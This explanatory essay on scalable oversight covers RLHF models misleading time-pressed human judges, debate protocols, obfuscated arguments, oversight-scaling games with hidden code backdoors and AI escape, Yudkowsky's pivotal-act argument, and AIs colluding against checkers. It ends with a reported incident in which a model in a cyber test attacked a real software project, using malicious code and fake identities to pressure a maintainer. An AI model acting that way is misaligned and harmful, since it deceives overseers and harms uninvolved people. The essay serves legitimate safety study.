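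A bad explanation can do harm. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply the scores. Because ratings are expensive, developers usually train against an automatic stand-in for the raters. Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training.

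In the first task, 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. They saw the model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

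| Task and training signal | Outputs that people misjudged, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a stand-in built for this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general stand-in | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two easiest tests as the stand-in | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

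The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their work more often. On the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become lazy.

This happened because people tended to check programs with two or three simple tests, and the trained model got better at passing such tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the one written after training passed only 26.8%, yet the later program passed every test that the human judge thought of. It was also harder to read, with fewer self-contained parts, so judges relied even more on their tests.

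*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast doubt on the finding about training. They examined the study's software and found that it had cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The automatic stand-in was not given the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

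Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They did not rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, or repeat the part with human judges.

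The figures in the table are therefore still useful as a measurement of people. Judges with little time accepted nearly half to two thirds of the persuasive wrong answers they saw. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, because a developer would normally notice and fix a model that couldn't see the question's source. Wen and colleagues also found that a model they trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

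Since then, researchers have mostly studied how to help the judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check whether statements by an AI were true. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. There are still few controlled studies like this one, and they test people on factual questions, which are much easier to judge than the safety report.

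### Written critiques

The simplest aid is a second model that criticises the first model's output. It lists possible flaws and where each one is. A person then checks which flaws are real and judges the output accordingly. This assumes that flaws are easier to confirm than to find, and that the critic reports the ones that matter.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested critiques of this kind on summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

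Mathematicians now use AI to check published work. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen papers in areas he follows. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if only 55% of the mistakes the AI flags were real, it would still be right five times in a row about one time in twenty. He also can't know how many mistakes it missed in the other papers.

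The same method gave much worse results in astrophysics. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude had found 872 "major errors" in published papers. The project had screened 50,000 papers but examined only 659 in depth. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of the errors were the AI's own, and that experts saw this quickly. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, who works on computer models of galaxies, looked at a few. The first on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this was perhaps generous, but the paper supported it with evidence. The AI's proposed correction relied on a single calibration method that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

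Torrey could dismiss the accusation because he knew the field. A layperson who couldn't follow the paper would probably have believed it, because it was specific, technical and confident. Critiques therefore help experts more than outsiders, unless the critic points to something an outsider can check, such as an input that crashes a program.

### Splitting the task

People can also break a large judgement into small ones. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with summaries of whole books. A model summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer passages, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. Judges who had not read the book could compare each summary with the few pages of text it was made from.

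To apply this to the safety report, the board would give each of the 40 experiments to a different reviewer. A second group would judge whether the experiments support the intermediate conclusions, and a third would judge whether those conclusions support the verdict. Each reviewer could finish their part within two weeks.

The method assumes that the quality of the whole depends only on what someone can see in the parts. Summaries nearly meet this assumption, although a clue in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter thirty. Plans often don't meet it. For example, one reviewer may approve a country's plan for new railways and another its plan for new housing, without either noticing that both need the same builders. In the safety report, all 40 experiments might be individually sound but rest on the same untested assumption that the model doesn't know it is being tested.

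Small errors also accumulate. If an argument has 100 essential parts and reviewers have a 1% chance of misjudging each one, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that they misjudge at least one.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate combines criticism with splitting a problem into parts, and the judge doesn't have to examine most of the parts. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person decides which one won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls on a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the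 critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then look up which version the company runs without having to understand the rest of the change.

If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 rounds can narrow a million steps to one, and the judge needs to be right only about that step.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proved that when both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the same very large class that a checker can decide by questioning a single untrusted prover. Debate replaces the polynomial arithmetic with the judge's verdicts on small questions, so it can be applied to arguments in ordinary language. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's verdict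 on the final step is correct. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of small question, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards one.

Trials with human judges have given mixed but improving results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

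In these experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judges had not, and could quote from it. In Khan's version, the software marked each quotation that appeared in the text, so judges could tell which quotations were genuine without reading the story. The debaters knew more than the judges, but the judges could follow their reasoning, so the experiments don't test the hardest case.

A later trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on subjects about which people already hold strong views. Judges assessed claims about Covid-19 and climate change, and did 4 to 10% better with a debate than with a single AI adviser. Judges who began with mainstream beliefs benefited most, but those who began as sceptics also moved towards the right answers.

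### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of that. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the earlier 896-bit number, which is the product of two large primes, is itself prime. A laptop can show in a second that she is wrong, though without finding the factors. Alice argues that if the number were not prime, it would have a factor below its square root. She divides that range into 1,000 stretches and claims that none contains a factor.

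Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false. The rules require him to pick one to challenge, but he can't tell which one is false without knowing where the factor is, and Alice doesn't know either. If he picks a stretch at random, her claim about it will almost certainly be true, and the judge will see her win the exchange.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments with people. A dishonest debater turns an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest debater knows that the argument has a flaw but cannot find it. Such flaws are easy to hide in long technical arguments, and the safety report might contain one even if its author did not intend to deceive.

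In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published one solution, in which debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge at any point. Honest debaters can then win efficiently, but the method loses much of debate's appeal because someone has to produce a complete justification of every part of the program.

The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 changes Bob's job instead.

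1. Alice gives an answer and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks his probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If neither of them can find a fault in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins. In the example, he can give each stretch a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. Over 1,000 stretches, that implies one factor on average, which defeats Alice's argument. She can't give more accurate probabilities, because she knows no more than he does about where the factor is.

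Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computation than Alice uses, can always find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself, so Alice must commit to a strategy first. An honest Bob then wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when she obfuscates.

This can also make honest arguments fail. Suppose that Alice is right, and that her argument has 100 independent steps, all of them essential. Bob can lower each step from certain to 99%. Each number looks reasonable, but together they give her conclusion only a 37% chance. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A programmer can supply one by running many overlapping tests, so that doubts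 about any single test make little difference. If all of Alice's efficient arguments are unstable, the judge rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and add that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on a precise combination of vague claims.

The main results also cover only questions where the right answer, whether yes or no, has an argument that someone could in principle check step by step with the help of human judgement. A claim about how a particular program behaves may qualify. The claim "this is the best strategy for the next thirty years" probably does not, because no sequence of small judgements could establish it.

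The protocol's history shows how hard it is to check a long argument. The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each claim instead. They co-authored the corrected version, dated July 2026.

### When the judge is much weaker

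AI companies hope to use trusted weaker models to supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this supervision stops working as the gap between the models grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win 10 games in 11.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other, some as overseers and others as opponents trying to get past them. They gave each model a general ability rating, based on a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each role. They fitted lines to the results to predict how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

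| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

All four results are bad for the overseer, and they get worse at larger gaps. The success rate is far higher in Debate than in the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin would succeed in Debate 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins the others.

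The predictions already account for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in strength make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. In games that strongly favour the opponent, a single step was best.

The experiments' design limits what the percentages show. No people took part, and the models misbehaved because they were told to. In the backdoor game, stronger models were more likely to write a malicious change that worked, but they were no better than weaker models at hiding a working one. The 10% therefore partly measures programming skill. Many of the backdoors would also have been obvious to a person.

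The slopes of the lines may be more informative. In debate, stronger models made better judges but not more successful debaters, so improving the judge helped. With backdoors, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that resemble debate in this respect. The contrast fits what Christiano conceded to Wentworth about checking software for security.

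### Masullo's draft

On the day that Alpöge released his AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed to prove the generalised version without any use of AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied the draft closely for months and given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. He and his colleagues had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it, but they published early because of the AI proof, and Vakil asked readers to check the draft quickly.

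Torres reports that, about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of different AI models. To read 940 pages in eight hours, a person would have to read nearly two pages a minute without a break, and these pages took a leading expert months.

The draft had no certificate, so this was a case for aided judgement. The models helped by identifying specific steps that might fail, which a number theorist could then examine. Several people using different models reported problems, which makes it less likely that the problems were one model's mistake. The reports do not by themselves settle whether the problems are fatal, since mathematicians have often repaired gaps in long proofs. If the models had found no problems, that would not have shown that the draft was right.

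### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can try to make people better judges instead of giving them a helper. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person, and its moves can baffle experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that grandmasters might not have, and tried to teach them those ideas.

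The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero rated one continuation clearly above another. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger along the higher-rated line, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They discarded candidates that the program's activity on human games could account for just as well, since people probably knew those already. To test whether each remaining concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions.

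Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

Only four players took part, and all of them studied the program's choices, so nobody knows how much they would have improved through practice alone. The test also treated whatever AlphaZero would play as the right answer. This is a sensible standard in chess, because the program has shown its strength by winning. If someone taught a country's planners an AI's concepts of good government in the same way, they would learn to agree with the AI, and their scores would rise whether or not the AI was right.

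Still, the study shows that experts can get past their current limits. People cannot yet judge some outputs only because no person has worked out the right concepts, and an AI that has those concepts may be able to teach them to people.

### Trusting the aid

People need a reason to trust every aid they use. If a board can't tell whether the author of the safety report is honest, it may not be able to tell whether the critic is either, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data.

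One reply is that people need little trust in a critic that only points to flaws, because they check what it points to. Checking catches false accusations if the people are competent to recognise them, as Torrey was, but it doesn't catch flaws that the critic misses or deliberately leaves out.

Developers can measure those omissions by planting flaws and counting how many the critic finds, but the results may not hold for flaws that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect faulty programs. When researchers had deliberately trained the model to write flawed code, the method rated a bad program as more likely to be faulty than a good one 99.3% of the time. On programs from a model that Wen and colleagues had trained themselves, where nobody had planted the flaws, it did no better than chance.

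People can also estimate how many flaws the report has by comparing the findings of two critics that work separately. If one finds 20 real flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second found half of what the first did. It probably finds about half of all the flaws, so the report has around 30, of which the two have found 25. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is too low when both critics have the same blind spot, because it leaves out the flaws that neither can find. Critics from different companies, with different training, are therefore a better choice than two copies of one model, though they may still share some blind spots because they learned from much the same human writing.

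Debate is meant to reduce the need for trust by making one side's gain the other's loss, so each side has a reason to expose the other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Training rewards discourage this, but they can't rule it out if a system has a goal that outweighs winning debates.

People can also come to trust an AI critic somewhat if it has a good track record, as they do with a chess program. Castillo-Ramirez has the beginnings of such a record in his field. The board has very little to go on, because the failures that worry it most have not happened yet.

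Some people would rather do the checking themselves. For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has paid $2.56 to the first reader to find an error in certain of his books. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026), he has put off examining reports that arrive after 25 November because readers with language models send them faster than he can check them. He wants to remain responsible for the accuracy of his work and does not want to delegate the task, but most of the recent reports in his sample repeated errors that other readers had already found. He could let a model set aside these duplicates at little risk, since a mistake would make him miss one correction, and still judge for himself whether new reports are right.

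## How arguments from usefulness to danger move between the two limits

A board that cannot check a safety report can delay the release. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that humanity as a whole will not be able to wait, and that people will be unable to check the AI outputs that could save them. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of arguments for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. The list is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

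### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. A developer who builds only weak, harmless systems therefore protects nobody. He compares this to building a sponge, which is harmless but doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

He thinks the leading developer will have to carry out a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is having an AI design nanomachines that burn all GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate doing this. He chose the example as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need.

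Some writers use "pivotal" more broadly, for anything that drastically improves humanity's chances. Suppose an AI copied fifty researchers into computers that ran them at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do 500,000 researcher-years of work on alignment in one year. They might still fail, but the copying would count as pivotal because it would change the odds so much. A paper on how self-driving lorries affect employment would not count, even if someone could argue that unemployment would lead to international tension and then to an AI arms race.

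Several researchers doubt that safety depends on one such act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argues that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a dangerous AI could otherwise have used to grow. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but objects to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI system. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight researchers. One of them says that most of the eight thought a single act by a small group was unlikely to be necessary.

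If these critics are right, people could rely on many modest outputs, none of which has to be enough on its own. Yudkowsky's argument about checking would still matter, because alignment research is one of those outputs and may be hard to check.

### The argument in four steps

The argument comes from points 7 and 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's list:

1. People cannot perform a pivotal act now. If they could, they would not need to wait for AI.
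2. An AI that makes the act possible must therefore have worked out something that people don't know, if only that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want.
3. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of that sequence.
4. So no output is both pivotal and something that people can check before they act on it.

Points 28 and 29 support step 3. Point 28 is that an AI smarter than people will search options that people don't consider, so people can't foresee them all. Point 29 is that an AI's outputs pass through the real world, which is huge and only partly understood, before they have consequences.

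The argument moves from generation to evaluation. Steps 1 and 2 establish that people could not have made the plan (*G* > *B* in the earlier notation), while step 3 is the claim that people cannot judge it (*E* > *B*).

### Does ignorance prevent checking?

A burglar who doesn't know the combination of a safe may need weeks to find it. If someone tells him the combination, he can check it in ten seconds. He lacked the kind of fact described in step 2, that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result he wants. As with the Riemann proof, people can lack a piece of knowledge and still be able to check it once they have it.

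In another example from Yudkowsky's essay, researchers built neural networks with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. The function that replaced it in many networks, max(*x*, 0), took decades to catch on, but a researcher can check that it helps by training the same network with each function and comparing the results.

He uses this example to explain what alignment research lacks. If people got a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. People today could not have written that textbook, yet he expects them to use it successfully. If an AI wrote a book with the same contents, people would be just as ignorant of its ideas beforehand, but they would have less reason to trust the author. The difficulty then comes from who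 wrote the book, which steps 1 and 2 don't mention.

The word "all" in step 3 also sets a very high standard, because people never know all the results of their own plans. A town that builds a bridge checks that it will carry the traffic, without predicting every other effect it will have. To act safely, people need to check the results that matter, and the four steps don't explain why people couldn't check those. People also don't usually need to review every option the AI considered. Someone who checks two factors by multiplying them doesn't need to know which other numbers the AI tried, although she might if the AI claimed that its answer was the best possible.

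Step 2 also has a gap, because people may be unable to do something only for lack of labour. A government might know how to repair the security flaws in its software but have too few programmers to do it. An AI could do the work of a million programmers without knowing anything the government's staff don't. Christiano expects the speed and low cost of AI to transform the world well before AI needs a superhuman understanding of most of it.

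Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from a now-closed site to which Yudkowsky contributed, distinguishes the two limits. It calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't predict its strategies. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if people could not recognise its strategies as successful even after seeing them in advance. Steps 1 and 2 establish at most the weaker property, but step 4 requires the stronger one.

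### Three premises that repair the argument

The argument is much better with three additional premises, each of which Yudkowsky supplies elsewhere in his list.

One is that *the plan acts on the open world*, so its side effects matter as well as its intended result. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerator gas and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 two other chemists warned that gases of this kind, by then also used in air conditioners and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Midgley had tested for the dangers people knew about, but nobody had thought to test for the kind that turned out to be the worst.

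This premise applies when people release something that acts on a large scale and is hard to reverse, such as a vaccine that spreads by itself or a new financial system. They want to know that it has no disastrous effect anywhere, but have no complete list of places to look. Trials help only if people can survive the failures. As Yudkowsky puts it, "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs". The premise doesn't apply to an output whose value lies in one stated property, such as a proof, or to one that people can keep in a laboratory.

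Another premise is that the producer may be adversarial. This requires that the AI has goals that conflict with people's, that it can pursue them by deception, and that a bad output could pass the check. If all three conditions hold, any output that people judge by reading it or by running a limited number of tests could be bad without their noticing.

Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people too, but Christiano sees no strong reason why it would have that ability by then. Developers would train the AI mainly for research and give it research tools, so it might become superhuman at research first.

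They also disagree about whether a second AI could catch the deception. Yudkowsky imagines one AI designing a nanomachine and another checking the design, with the two secretly agreeing to share the universe if the checker approves it. Christiano replies that developers needn't depend on the checker's motives, because training can select for systems that raise compelling objections. As with debate, such training discourages cooperation between the two AIs but can't rule it out. The checker would need to withhold its objections only once, because nobody could recall the nanomachine after its release.

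The remaining premise is that *the design may work by regularities the reader doesn't know*. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold. A companion page to Arbital's, *strong uncontainability*, makes the same point about the tenth century, when even someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to work until they learned how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

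Arbital says only that people would fail to recognise the design as a good one "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". If they ran it, they would feel the cold air within minutes. They could also learn the missing physics, perhaps starting with a hand pump that gets warm as it compresses air. The premise therefore makes an output uncheckable only when people can't safely try it and can't follow or trust an explanation of it.

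How often this happens depends on the field. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a likely case, because it is complicated and past discoveries about it were often surprising. Chemistry is a less likely case, because people know its rules precisely enough to be confident that no AI will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. The page leaves open whether a superintelligence would have designs that people could never understand, even after seeing them work, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner.

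Christiano accepts that there are some outputs that people cannot judge. One of the serious difficulties of alignment he lists is that an AI might tamper with its sensors by exploiting facts unknown to people, who could not recognise the tampering even if they studied its proposed actions for a very long time.

The three premises apply very differently to different outputs:

| Output | Do unforeseen side effects matter? | Could an adversarial producer get a bad one past the check? | Could unknown regularities defeat the check? |
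|---|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof of a theorem that people have stated | Hardly | Only through a bug or a misread statement | No, because the rules are fixed |
| A protein that should attach to a target in the laboratory | Little, while it stays there | Yes, with a protein that sticks to everything, unless people test for that | Rarely, because the test measures attachment directly |
| A vaccine that spreads by itself among wild animals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
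| Nanomachines that burn every GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The repaired argument is strong for an output like the nanomachines, partly because its premises reinforce one another. People who don't understand how a design works can't rely on the AI to explain it if the AI may be lying, and they can't safely find out by trying it if one failure would be a catastrophe.

It doesn't establish that *every* pivotal output is of this kind. Yudkowsky supports that claim mainly by saying that people have looked for a pivotal act weak enough to be safe and haven't found one, and that there is no reason why one should exist. The failed search is some evidence, but it hardly justifies his flat statement that no such act exists, particularly as people's ideas about what AI can do have changed a great deal since he wrote it.

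### What research practice supports

Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it conflicts with practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

This is good evidence against step 3 in its original form. An airline that could never design a jet engine can still run one on a test stand for thousands of hours and ask other engineers to look for faults in the design. If people could check only what they knew how to make, they could hardly buy any advanced technology.

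The experience Christiano appeals to is less helpful for the hardest cases, because "easier" means only that *E* is less than *G*, whereas people need *E* to be within their budget, *B*. If people would need 1,000 years to produce a result, and checking it is a hundred times easier, the check still takes ten years. If the ratio stays the same, people need longer to check an AI's work the further the AI gets ahead of what they could have done.

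Researchers also work under favourable conditions, since they can usually repeat an experiment and survive a failure, and most of their colleagues are honest and about as clever as they are. Christiano himself doubts that all of this will carry over to alignment. He writes that humanity usually solves technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it in time. He expects that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

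He adds that his point about verification isn't central to his hopes for alignment. His reply is a good reason to reject Yudkowsky's certainty, but it doesn't show that people could check any particular pivotal output, and he doesn't claim it does.

### The same slide in optimistic arguments

Optimists often make a similar mistake in the opposite direction. They observe that ordinary work is easier to check than to produce, and conclude that people will be able to check the work of an AI that is smarter than they are and may be trying to deceive them.

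Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, came close to this in a 2024 series of essays. He wrote that a paper takes him months or years to write, but that he can tell whether someone else's is any good in a couple of hours, "though perhaps longer to catch fraud". He expected teams of experts to spend a lot of time on each example of an AI's work during training, and to catch much of its misbehaviour even if the AI was somewhat smarter than they were.

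The two cases differ in the risk of fraud. Researchers usually want their papers to be correct and know about as much as their readers. An AI that misbehaves in its research is more like a fraudster who is more capable than the reviewers. Aschenbrenner recognised that the advantage of judging work over producing it has limits, and noted that GPT-3 could not reliably detect misconduct by GPT-4. His example of judging papers therefore supports his hope for the early stages much better than for the later ones.

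Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, didn't accept the example even for human papers. Psychologists spent years building on findings that later failed to replicate. By his recollection, alignment researchers took four to eight months to decide that a well-known method for detecting a language model's beliefs was bad, although many had read the original paper. He also pointed out that a good reviewer of alignment research has to judge whether its insights will be useful later, as well as whether the authors ran their experiments properly.

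Scher suspected that people overrate their skill because they remember the bad papers they correctly rejected. Suppose that of 100 papers, 60 are obviously bad, 30 look sound but lead nowhere, and 10 are valuable. A reviewer who can spot only the obviously bad ones will reject 60 papers and be right every time. She will also accept the other 40, though only 10 of them are valuable.

He separated two claims that optimists tend to treat as one. He thought it very likely that evaluating AI-written alignment research is at least slightly easier than doing the research. But he thought it might not be enough easier to make a real difference to whether people can hand the research over to AI. In the optimists' favor, he suggested that when many AI systems work in parallel, some mistaken approvals may do little harm, because follow-up work will reveal which ideas were useful. That would limit the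 harm from papers that waste time, but not from a mistaken conclusion that a dangerous model is safe.

In a more careful version of the optimistic argument, developers would train an AI on tasks whose answers they can check, add some training on harder tasks with the help of other AI systems, and then trust it with questions they can't check, including how to make the next generation of AI safe. In an online discussion of such a plan, "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?", Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones honestly.

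He illustrated the problem with an essay contest. Suppose a charitable foundation offers a prize for explaining what it gets wrong about AI risk, and its judges always choose an essay arguing that the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. If the foundation trained an AI on those verdicts, the AI would learn to write reassuring essays, and nobody there would notice anything wrong. Another participant asked why success on easily checked tasks should carry over to a task that nobody can check.

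The plan's defender replied that people could judge how the AI thinks instead of judging its conclusions. They would look at how it changes its mind in response to new evidence, and train it to do so as the most reasonable people do. If it kept reasoning that way for a long time, its conclusions should be about as good as the ones those people would have reached with much more time. He made this conditional on the AI not seriously faking its good behaviour, looking very competent and safe, and being likely to stay that way without supervision.

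This is a reasonable answer, since people often trust a doctor because of how she reasons about cases they understand. But most of the difficulty lies in meeting its conditions. Confirming that the AI isn't faking is hard for the same reasons as confirming the conclusion of the 300-page safety report. Success on checkable tasks shows that the AI is competent, but the plan also requires it to be honest.

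### Dangerous systems with checkable outputs

Both slides concern harm to people who act on a bad output. An AI system can also be dangerous when all its outputs are good, just as a locksmith can fit an excellent lock and keep a copy of the key, which testing the lock will not reveal.

Yudkowsky treats this danger separately, in points 8 and 9 of his list. He argues that abilities can't be neatly separated. For example, a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He concludes that an AI able to perform a pivotal act would also be able to kill everyone, and would refrain only if its developers had successfully designed it to. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its design actively keeps it stable. If he is right, running such a system is dangerous even when people can check its output perfectly.

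Events in 2026 count against the stronger claim, made by some people, that any AI that can do important things people can't must be dangerous in this way. Models that surpass people at finding proofs are in wide use, and one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing a catastrophe. So AI can surpass people in a difficult and valuable field before it is capable of feats such as designing nanomachines that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky's own claim is about systems that have reached that level, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

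An incident in July 2026 is a warning in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. This output is about as easy to check as any could be, because a model either returns the correct flag or doesn't.

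In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project unrelated to the challenge. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer noticed and refused, and the institute has found no evidence of harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

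If the institute had checked only whether the flag was right, it would have learned nothing about the attack. Its security team discovered the incident by noticing unusual data leaving the test system. The maintainer did correctly judge one output, the malicious code. However, the institute says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The conditions were unusually permissive. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and nobody had told them not to deceive real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where it had everything it needed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber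 test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, while a related model with safeguards, Fable 5, is generally available.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it might have been mistaken. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

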